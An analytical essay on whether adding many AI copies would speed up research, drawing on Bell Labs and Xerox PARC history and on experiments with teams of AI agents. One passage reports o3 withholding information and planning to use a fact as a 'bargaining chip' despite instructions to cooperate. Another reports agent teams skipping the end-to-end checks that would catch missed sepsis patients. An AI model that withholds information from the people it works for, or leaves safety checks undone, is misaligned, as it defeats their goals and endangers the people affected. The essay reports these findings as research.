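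After the Second World War, the physicist William Shockley persuaded managers to put Bell's solid-state researchers in one group. Its budget of about half a million dollars a year could support 20 to 30 scientists, and probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors, the materials used to make transistors. Shockley calculated that an external electric field should make a semiconductor amplify. When the group tried it, the effect was about a thousandth of what he predicted.

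Shockley's colleague John Bardeen suggested that electrons were getting stuck at the surface. Bardeen and Walter Brattain ran experiments to test this, and in late 1947 one of the experiments amplified a current for a reason nobody had expected, involving a type of charge carrier that physicists had been ignoring. Once Shockley understood the carrier's importance, he designed a better transistor on paper.

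Extra physicists could not have started with Shockley's final design, because the idea behind it came from a surprising result in an experiment meant to explain a failure. The group's early reports did not mention amplifiers. But Nelson also points out that a well-known 1931 theoretical article contained most of what physicists needed to understand semiconductors, and that almost all of them had missed some of the essential points. Many capable AI copies working through the consequences of published theories might have noticed those points much sooner. They would still have needed the very pure crystals that Bell's metallurgists had learned to grow.

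Nobody planned who would work with whom. Researchers exchanged ideas informally and could drop their own work to help a colleague. Nelson thought this freedom was important because scientists often have hunches they can't yet put into words, so a research director knows less than they do about which work is promising. Patel's central AI would have the same problem if its copies reported only in writing. However, Nelson admitted he had found few specific examples of how the researchers helped one another.

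About 85% of Bell Labs' scientists and engineers developed specific devices and systems. A slammed door could change how an early transistor behaved, and Bell Labs spent more on making transistors reliable, useful and cheap to produce than on the original research.

### Choosing problems

Bell had so many researchers, and a telephone network that covered so much of the country, that it needed a way to bring the right problems to the right people. It gave this job to systems engineers, who made up about 10% of its staff and at times were about as numerous as its basic researchers. Eric Gilliam, who writes about the history of research laboratories, describes their work in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* The engineers followed the latest research and also knew which parts of the network wore out, what repairs cost and how the factories worked.

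Systems engineers looked for problems that others might miss, such as a large expense hidden in a maintenance budget. One Bell executive liked to say that a new plastic covering for telephone cables had saved more money than the laboratory's entire research budget for the decade in which chemists developed it.

Basic researchers at Bell Labs could choose their own projects, but they were expected to pick ones relevant to the telephone business, and they could not refuse a colleague's request for help. When John Pierce joined in 1936, his managers told him to research vacuum tubes and left him alone. He later called this close to "cruel and unusual punishment." He found out what would be useful by talking to people.

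AI copies could do much of a systems engineer's reading and could probably keep up with far more research and repair records than any person. Pierce's experience suggests they would also need to talk to the people who use the results. Most of this evidence comes from managers and researchers recalling a successful laboratory, so it may exaggerate how well the system worked.

Thomas Edison's laboratory was organized differently. Gilliam, in *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs*, describes it as a way for Edison to carry out more of his own ideas. Most of his staff did experiments he had chosen, and Gilliam thinks the laboratory's work would probably have stopped without him. A company with one excellent AI researcher and many ordinary ones could work the same way.

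Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a research firm in Massachusetts, built the early ARPAnet, the network that led to the internet, with eight people. The engineer in charge wanted the group to be small enough that everyone could understand the whole project. Bell's managers, who had a staff of thousands, had not seen the network's value.

### The factory and the monopoly

Bell's researchers also had a direct route from an idea to a product. AT&T ran the telephone network and owned Western Electric, which manufactured the equipment for it. In 1955 the Bell chemist Morris Tanenbaum made a new kind of silicon transistor, using a sample his metallurgist colleagues had prepared, and noted that evening that it would be easy to manufacture. Gertner thinks this connection between research, manufacturing and use may be the main reason for Bell's success.

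But few companies could have paid for such a laboratory. AT&T had a regulated monopoly on American telephone service, and a few cents of every dollar customers spent on toll calls went to research and development at Bell Labs and Western Electric, according to Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*. This income let managers support work that might not pay off for decades. In Physics Today's *Is legendary Bell Labs the US's gold standard for innovation*, a former researcher recalls that the money for basic research disappeared after the government broke up the telephone system in the 1980s.

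The monopoly also delayed some of the benefits. Butler (2010) says in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, a reply to the first of these articles, that AT&T often waited to introduce its own innovations so it could earn an adequate return on them. Bell researchers first described a cellular network in the late 1940s, but technicians did not begin testing one in Chicago until the late 1970s. Engineering and regulation also caused some of that delay.

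It is therefore hard to know how much of Bell's success came from its organization and how much from secure funding. Fast AI copies might reduce the need for patient investors, but less so for projects that need trials on a real telephone network.

### How the transistor left Bell Labs

In 1952, while facing an antitrust lawsuit, AT&T began licensing its transistor patents to anyone who paid $25,000. It also taught other companies how to use them. According to the Computer History Museum's *1952*, more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium that April and toured Western Electric's transistor factory. Bell published the technical material in volumes that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's Cookbook."

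Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, compared 72 of Bell's transistor patents with similar patents from other companies. After the licensing began, other companies' citations to the Bell patents rose by about 135% relative to the comparison group. The rise was about 600% among companies that had attended a Bell symposium and about 100% among those that had not. The companies that had not attended still accounted for about two thirds of the total increase because there were so many of them.

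Companies without direct contact could therefore learn a great deal from Bell's patents and books, which supports the idea that AI copies could too. The much larger rise among attendees may mean that the visits taught them things the documents left out. However, the companies that attended were probably already the most interested in transistors. Citing a patent also doesn't prove that a company could make a working transistor.

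Bell Labs invented most of the technology behind the microchip, but Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented the microchip itself. In an interview for the Computer History Museum (2008), the historian Michael Riordan guessed that about 90% of the silicon technology in the microchips of the 1960s came from Bell Labs.

In a 2007 article for The Electrochemical Society Interface, Riordan traced how the know-how reached Fairchild. Shockley left Bell in 1955 to start his own company in California. His former colleagues refused to join him, so he hired talented young scientists, of whom only Robert Noyce had much experience with semiconductors. The company learned from Bell's papers and from visits by Bell researchers. In December 1956 it received a copy of an article on using an oxide layer to control where impurities enter silicon, nine months before a journal published it.

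Shockley was a difficult manager, and he lost interest in the product his company had set out to make. In September 1957 several of his best researchers left to found Fairchild. About two months later, one of them, Jean Hoerni, wrote down the idea for the planar process, a way of making transistors that became the basis of microchip manufacturing.

This is some of the best evidence that organization matters, because many of the same people, with much the same know-how, did far better at a company with different managers and goals. It also shows that a new company can catch up quickly, since Shockley's staff took less than two years to learn a technology that Bell had spent a decade developing, though Bell helped them.

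Bell's own failure to develop the microchip had a simpler cause, according to *How Bell Labs Missed the Microchip* (Riordan, 2006). Jack Morton, the vice president in charge of electronics, did not recognize the chip's potential, and he was so intimidating that nobody challenged him. AI copies that had all learned to defer to the same manager might also leave that manager's mistakes unchallenged.

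### What Xerox lost

Xerox, which made photocopiers, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970. Within a few years, its researchers built the Alto, an early personal computer with a mouse and a graphical display, as well as the Ethernet network and the laser printer. Robert Taylor, who led many of the computer scientists, expected them to attend a weekly meeting where one person presented an idea and the others argued about it. The scientists also used the Alto for their own work, so they soon found its faults.

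Xerox did not sell a computer based on this work until 1981, when it released the Star. The Star cost more than $16,000, and an office usually needed several. IBM introduced a personal computer the same year for about a tenth of that price. Apple's engineers had visited PARC in 1979, and Larry Tesler, a researcher who had shown them its software, joined Apple the next year.

Xerox developed the laser printer, which earned far more than PARC had cost, though people often tell this story as if the company had thrown away the whole computer industry. Henry Chesbrough, of Harvard Business School and later Berkeley, studied 35 companies and projects that grew out of Xerox's research. A few, including Adobe and the network company 3Com, became very valuable, but the successful ones had usually changed their business plans substantially after leaving. Xerox might not have made those changes if it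 had kept the projects.

The laser printer suited Xerox's existing business, and its inventor, Gary Starkweather, had come to PARC from the company's laboratories in New York. The Alto needed new customers and a different kind of sales staff. More researchers at PARC would not have solved that problem. Copying the Alto's designers might have helped, because the copies could have worked in the product divisions while the originals stayed in the laboratory.

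### Why companies gave up basic research

The economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and their colleagues have studied large numbers of American companies. They found that publications by company scientists declined in a range of industries between 1980 and 2006. Investors also placed less value on a company's scientific research, though they valued its patents about as much as before. Companies still needed science, but they increasingly relied on universities and small firms to do it.

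Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer found in data on about 800,000 company publications that a company did more research when its own inventions used the results and less when its rivals' inventions did. Unlike most companies, AT&T could tolerate rivals benefiting from Bell Labs' discoveries because it had a monopoly on telephone service.

Universities did not fully replace the lost laboratories. They produce a great deal of knowledge, but often not in a form that a company can turn into a product. Noahpinion's *The dream of bringing back Bell Labs* adds that corporate laboratories tend to have people from many fields working together, while universities keep them apart. In a further study, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found that new university knowledge had little effect on established companies' research unless it came as an invention or with a trained scientist.

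That raises doubts about any plan that relies on AI copies reading published papers. But the companies may have ignored the papers because their staff lacked the time to read them or the training to use them, and AI copies would have both. Cheap AI researchers could also make basic research affordable again, although companies would still worry about rivals using the results.

### How AI know-how has spread

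In 2017, eight Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI used it to build its GPT models and released ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot with a mass audience, in November 2022. At the time, OpenAI had a few hundred employees, while Google's parent company had nearly 200,000. Google had built a similar chatbot but had not released it to the public.

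Google kept its know-how even though all eight of the transformer's inventors had left by 2023. It combined its two main AI laboratories that year and later returned to the front of the field. It had fallen behind in 2022 mainly because of a decision about products, as Xerox had with the Alto. OpenAI got the central idea from Google's research paper, but still had to run expensive experiments to find out how well the idea worked in much larger models.

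DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed its o1 model to the public. R1 came close to o1 on many reasoning tests, and DeepSeek credited about 200 people for it. A study by the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China. They must have learned much of what they knew from published work, their own experiments and other companies' models.

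DeepSeek had a small staff but a lot of computing equipment. The widely quoted cost figure of about $5.6 million covers only the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, and excludes earlier experiments. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had already bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The case shows that a leading AI company doesn't need thousands of researchers, but not that a small company can do without compute.

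xAI relied more on experienced people. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 with 11 others, many from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2024 it installed 100,000 chips in a data center in Memphis in about four months, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 model was at or near the top of several benchmarks. So a new organization with experienced staff and a great deal of money could catch up in about two years. Keeping those people was harder, and half of the 12 founders had left by February 2026.

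Meta already had thousands of AI staff and a very large supply of chips when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the model disappointed many users. That summer Meta paid about $14 billion for a large stake in the data company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory, and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It was far better than Llama 4 and competitive with the leading models on some tests, but Meta acknowledged that it was weaker at coding and long tasks.

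In late 2026 the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta's experience suggests that hiring can bring in a lot of know-how within a year, particularly when several colleagues move together, as with the star analysts who changed banks. It also suggests that money, chips and a large staff had not been enough before those hires. We can't tell how much of Meta's improvement came from the new people, because it reorganized its research and bought more computing at the same time.

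### What the gap between models can tell us

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give a rough idea of how fast AI know-how spreads. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best of them were about a year behind the best closed models. In October 2025, using a combined score from many benchmarks, it put the average gap at about three months. The gap was still a matter of months in late 2026.

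If AI companies depended on know-how that takes outsiders many years to acquire, the gap should have been much larger. Its size is therefore good evidence against the strongest version of the view that know-how stays inside organizations, at least for the know-how needed to build a language model.

But the gap doesn't show how long a company would need to discover the same things on its own. A follower knows which approaches have worked and can avoid many failed experiments. It can also train its model on the answers of a leader's model, a method called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Through distillation, a follower acquires some of a model's abilities without learning how the leader's researchers chose their experiments.

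The gap also covers only public models. Leading companies often use stronger models internally before they release them, and some open-weight models do better on benchmarks than in ordinary work. A three-month delay can mean a larger difference in ability when progress is fast. Most importantly for takeoff forecasts, a company that replaced its staff with copies while it led the field would have nobody ahead of it to imitate.

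### Famous laboratories and forgotten ones

Writers study Bell Labs because it succeeded. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* notes that Bell Labs tends to dominate any discussion of industrial research. If we look only at Bell, we may credit its success to its long corridors, mixed teams or freedom of choice without knowing how many mediocre laboratories also had them. General Motors and General Electric had research laboratories in the 1970s too, but far fewer people write about how those were organized.

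The same problem arises inside Bell Labs, because Nelson chose the transistor group for what it invented. If Bell's 500 researchers had worked in groups of 13, there would have been about 38 groups, and the best of them would look exceptional even if luck accounted for much of the difference between groups. DeepSeek is likewise the best known of many small AI companies, most of which never came close to the leaders.

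Cases in which some things changed and others stayed the same are better evidence than a list of what Bell Labs did. Fairchild had many of Shockley's researchers under different management, and Meta changed its research leadership while keeping its money and chips. Arora and Belenzon's studies are also better evidence than success stories because they include many ordinary companies as well as famous ones. None of these is a controlled experiment.

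### Headcount, organization and access

These cases give little support to the idea that a breakthrough needs a very large research staff. The groups that made the transistor and the early ARPAnet were each small enough to fit in one room. A large staff was more useful later, when Bell had to turn a fragile device into a reliable product. AI copies may likewise help most when people already know what has to be done and can divide the work, and less when the next experiment depends on an unexpected result from the last one.

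Small groups also depended on other people's work. Shockley's group used crystals from Bell's metallurgists, and DeepSeek used published research and chips designed by Nvidia. Counting only a group's members therefore understates the work behind its invention. But a company that replaced its researchers with AI copies would not also have to replace all of those outsiders.

Even when able people had the know-how they needed, how they were organized made a large difference. Shockley's researchers could not do their best work under him, and Xerox could not sell what its researchers had built. Adding AI copies to either company would not have fixed either problem, and someone, human or AI, would still have had to notice that the organization was the cause.

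Every group here that reached the front of its field also had good problems and the equipment to work on them. Bell's problems came from its telephone network, and the new AI companies that caught up had thousands of chips. An AI company already has both for its own research, but it would need somebody else to give it access to a chipmaker's factories or a drug company's patients.

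## How groups of AI agents perform as they grow

Companies and researchers have begun to run groups of AI agents on engineering and research, so evidence about the effects of adding copies no longer comes only from human teams. Most controlled experiments still use 20 agents or fewer, far short of the 30,000 copies that Davidson and Houlden imagine.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the simplest kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and in the fourth, they had a lead but could also talk to one another. Each team had the same total budget as the single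 agent, so each member had a smaller budget.

Teams did best on financial analysis. A single agent completed 35% of the tasks, while a team with a lead completed 63% because its members could study company filings, news and operations separately. In PlanCraft, which tests planning in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. One team split making a stone wall into looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although a single agent needed only three steps. Across all six benchmarks, the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

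The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. Once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, a team usually did no better. This rule was correct for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software engineering and command-line work. In a later version of the paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule rather than a universal principle.

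The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The leading models of late 2026 can do many of the same tasks alone, so the rule implies that they would gain even less from working on them in teams. But a company would probably save its teams for problems that one agent can't solve, where the rule allows for larger gains.

The equal budgets also limit what we can learn from the study about takeoff. Forecasters usually assume that a company adds copies along with the computing power to run them, but Kim and colleagues divided a fixed amount among the agents, averaging only 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial. Their results are more useful for deciding how to spend a given budget than for predicting what another 10,000 copies would add.

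### Twenty agents instead of ten

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes another experiment, in which the amount of work grew with the team. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request and send information at no cost and were told to maximize the group's revenue. With perfect cooperation, ten agents would finish about 204 tasks in 20 rounds, and twenty agents would finish about 400.

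| Model | Tasks finished by 10 agents | Tasks finished by 20 agents | Change in tasks per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | −9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | −23% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | −9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | −52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 | −19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 108 | −13% |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | +7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 27 | +14% |

Output per agent fell for six of the eight models. The two exceptions were the models that had done worst with ten agents. Yadav and colleagues also report a much steeper fall in what they call pipeline efficiency, but they seem to have calculated it differently for the two team sizes, so output per agent is a better measure.

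If we describe the effect of doubling the number of agents with an exponent like λ, it is about 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and zero for DeepSeek-R1, though DeepSeek-R1's results varied widely between runs. These values are not estimates of λ for research, because the agents were exchanging facts rather than looking for new ones. They suggest that λ depends on the model, whereas forecasters usually give all AI copies the same value.

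Some agents withheld information even though they lost nothing by sharing it. Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to test whether the agents were unwilling or unable to cooperate. OpenAI's o3 reached 95% of the maximum when software answered every request, but only 15% when software made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer. About 39% of o3's recorded private thoughts contained language about withholding or bargaining, such as a plan to use one fact as "a great bargaining chip." Those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language.

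The o3 result casts doubt on Patel's expectation that hoarding will disappear in AI firms, but a small bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's output. Three short instructions on when to ask, send and submit doubled GPT-5-mini's output. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, applied Brooks's argument about adding programmers to groups of 1 to 32 agents building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in groups of about eight. They did not measure the quality of the software or how long it took to build at each group size, so the result does not show which size is best. An agent may use fewer tokens because it has less to do.

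They also built a version of Brooks's surgical team, with a coordinator and specialists. It completed 86% of the required functions, compared with 82% for Anthropic's Claude Code, but took about a third longer. The difference in quality is small for a test with five applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models did worse together than one did alone.

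### Responsibility for the whole product

When a manager divides work into parts, it may be nobody's job to check the finished product. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One job was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching that many cases in the test would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal mattered more.

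With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. On the second job, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well alone will behave well in a team, or that a more capable model will solve the problem.

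Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they knew. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less likely to act when others could act instead. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but much less of it in the news task.

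Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Naming a lead without written requirements helped some models more than others.

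The coders were mostly following their instructions when they kept to their own modules. People in human organizations also tend to focus on their own parts, which is one reason Bell Labs paid systems engineers to think about the whole telephone network. An experienced organization knows which checks get skipped unless someone is responsible for them. A new group of copies doesn't know this, but a company can tell them in a few sentences once it has learned what to write.

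### A compiler and a web browser

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost about $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile Linux, a large operating system, for three types of processor.

None of the copies was in charge. Each one chose a task, claimed it by putting a small text file in a shared folder, and merged its changes into the common code when it finished. Every session started without memory of earlier ones, so the copies kept notes on their progress and on failed approaches.

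This worked well while the copies had hundreds of failing tests to divide among themselves. It broke down when they started compiling Linux, which was in effect one enormous test. All 16 copies ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. To solve this, Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. The copies could then find different bugs in different files. He also gave some copies special jobs, such as merging duplicate code, writing documentation or criticizing the design.

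The finished compiler produced slower programs than GCC with its optimizations turned off, and still needed GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. The copies also had a great deal of help from earlier engineers, whose written standard, large collections of tests and working compiler hold much of what people have learned in decades of writing C compilers. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment the copies worked in.

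Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had more trouble organizing its agents because it ran hundreds at once. In its first design, described in January 2026, all agents were equal and claimed tasks in a shared file. They held claims too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then let agents work without claims and rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

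Cursor next separated the agents into planners, which studied the code and created tasks, and workers, which each focused only on finishing one task. A judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Agents organized this way wrote a web browser of more than a million lines of code in about a week. Cursor also tried adding an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts, but removed the role because it caused more delays than it prevented.

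The browser was less impressive than its size suggests. Outside developers found that the published code did not compile at first, and it used existing libraries for some important parts. Cursor reported in February 2026 that requiring every change to be free of errors had slowed all the agents down, because many of them rushed to fix the same small mistake. The company decided to tolerate a low rate of errors and correct them later.

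Both projects ended up with roles that human engineers would recognize, but did not need every human role. Cursor's experience with the integrator fits Srinivasan and colleagues' finding that extra review often doesn't help. The projects divided the work differently. Carlini changed the test so that 16 equal copies could work separately, while Cursor created a hierarchy. Neither project had a comparison group, so we don't know how far a single agent would have got with the same money.

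### A contest with human researchers

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. Contestants publish their code, so each can build on the last record. According to METR's history of the contest, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

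Most of that speed-up came from using or adapting ideas from elsewhere. Ideas that contributors invented for the contest made training only 1.6 times as fast, though one of them, a training method called Muon, was later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. None of the four contained a deep new idea, but METR notes that recent human records look much the same. One agent discovered that the code had been ignoring a setting, unnoticed, for months.

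In a separate analysis, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human labour, which costs roughly $2,500. The estimate comes mainly from interviews with two frequent contributors. METR then asked agents to improve on a record from March 2026 and calculated each model's "expenditure horizon," the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent. Agents are better value than people only below that budget.

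The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, enough to pay a person for a 1.2% improvement. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper agents would not have saved much.

Even if an agent does better than a person with $1,000, running it twice may not double the gain. METR explains why by comparing research to picking apples. Agents pick the low apples faster and more cheaply than people do, but they can't reach the high ones. A second copy has the same reach as the first, so it has no low apples left to pick. If this is right, extra copies soon stop helping with a given problem, and the company has to wait for a better model or rely on people.

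Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger search. For two weeks, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the training method and its settings. They ran about 10,000 experiments. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

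Both agents relied heavily on methods that people had recently published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the starting point. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they often added parts without checking whether the old ones were still useful.

The agents also missed information available to them. Claude Code found one of its most useful methods only because Prime Intellect had to restart it and it then looked at the latest human entries. Codex took about 74 hours to move from one method to a closely related one. An agent monitoring the project missed Codex's best result because Codex had not yet saved it to the shared record. Human contestants who follow the public entries and talk to one another would probably have noticed some of these things sooner.

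Intology, whose agent set one of the four AI-credited records, found in its *NanoGPT-Bench* that coding agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress. The agents used most of their computing power to tune settings and rarely tried new algorithms. In an earlier test, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, agents tried to reproduce 19 known improvements one at a time. Without hints, they recovered no more than a fifth of the speed-up.

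Newer models have done much better on their own. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 attempts at the step-counting version, each with eight GPUs and no internet access. The starting method took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. These percentages are not directly comparable with Intology's 9.3%, but the difference between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 shows that such figures quickly go out of date.

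None of the 153 attempts produced a fundamentally new method. People can reasonably disagree about how much that matters. Human contestants also got most of their speed-up from existing ideas, so a company could make a lot of progress with agents that combine known ideas well. But the agents in the May experiment depended on people for new ideas. A company that had replaced its researchers would have to get those ideas from outside or from its AI copies.

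Prime Intellect found that the best models stood out mainly for how they ran and interpreted experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, even when their own coding mistake had caused it. Stronger ones retested ideas that had failed under earlier conditions. Opus 5 set a record by returning to a setting it had already tried, and Fable 5 found pairs of changes that helped together although each did harm alone. A list of failed ideas would have misled these models unless it also recorded the conditions of each test, and the same applies to the records a company keeps for its AI copies.

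### Copies that think alike

The models Prime Intellect used came from different companies and worked separately, yet almost all of them found the same winning ideas. Copies of a single model should find even more of the same ideas, which is what Trammell meant when he warned that their biases are correlated.

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model propose 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 ideas per topic, or 5%, remained. Reviewers rated the model's best ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but the model soon ran out of different ideas.

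Using several different models helps less than one might expect because their answers are often alike. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. The models probably resemble one another because their developers train them on similar text and reward similar kinds of answers. They also share mistakes. In another study that year, when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

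Repeated attempts can still help when a computer can recognize a correct answer. Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) had a model try a set of software problems many times. It solved 16% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. But each further gain took many more attempts than the last. Without an automatic check, the usual ways of picking the best answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

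A simple example shows why similar copies reach a limit. Suppose a model solves 10% of problems on its first attempt. It could have a 10% chance of solving each problem, or a 20% chance of solving each problem in one half and no chance with the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Solved if every problem has a 10% chance | Solved if half have a 20% chance and half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
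| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The two models perform equally well on the first attempt. After 100 attempts, one has solved nearly every problem, while the other has solved only half because its copies all fail on the same problems. These numbers illustrate METR's comparison with apple-picking. A company that tested only one copy could not tell which kind of model it had.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

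- **More randomness.** Developers can make a model choose less likely words, but Jiang and colleagues still found very similar answers with settings meant to increase variety.
- **Several answers at once.** Asking a model to list several answers and estimate how likely each one is made its creative writing about 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in a 2025 study. Varied stories are easier to produce than varied research ideas that work.
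- **Mixed models.** Kim and colleagues combined strong and weak models on a web-search task. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, but mixed teams with a lead scored nearly 13 points lower.
- **Separate teams.** Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 in Wang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps partly because the teams did not all follow the same early lead.
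- **Different assignments.** Carlini's random choice of files forced the copies to work on different bugs, without requiring them to think differently.

Giving copies different assignments is probably the most dependable remedy in engineering, where somebody can list the parts that need work. This is harder in research, because the company may not know which directions exist. Having copies read different parts of an organization's archive might help them start from different ideas, but only if the archive contains views that the model's training left out.

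### Agents in mathematics

The limits on novelty look less firm in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. AI can therefore do more than combine published methods in small ways, at least where it can check its work exactly.

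Mathematics also suits large numbers of copies unusually well. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm a proof automatically, so a company could have thousands of copies attempt a proof separately and would need only one to succeed. If one copy proves a smaller result, the others can use it without repeating the work or trusting the copy that found it. Experimental results are harder to share because another copy has to know how the experiment went and whether the result was noise.

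Some mathematical systems divide the work among only a few roles. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, from early 2026, has one agent propose a solution, a second look for mistakes and a third revise it. Its developers found that a model acting as a separate checker often noticed errors it had missed while writing the proof. When they applied Aletheia to 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it settled 13, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. More than two thirds of the candidate solutions that experts graded were fundamentally wrong, so people still had a lot to check.

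Less is publicly known about how many agents worked on the later proofs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that a startup called Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. Its research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. We can't infer from the length of the run how many copies took part or how they shared partial results, and the finished proof leaves out the failed attempts. The proof may have required thousands of copies, or one very capable model may have done most of the work.

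## How much AI labour has sped up AI companies so far

AI companies now use their own models throughout their research. The best public evidence on whether this has made them faster is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals and gradable results.

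### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not try those models itself.

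The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR made other choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

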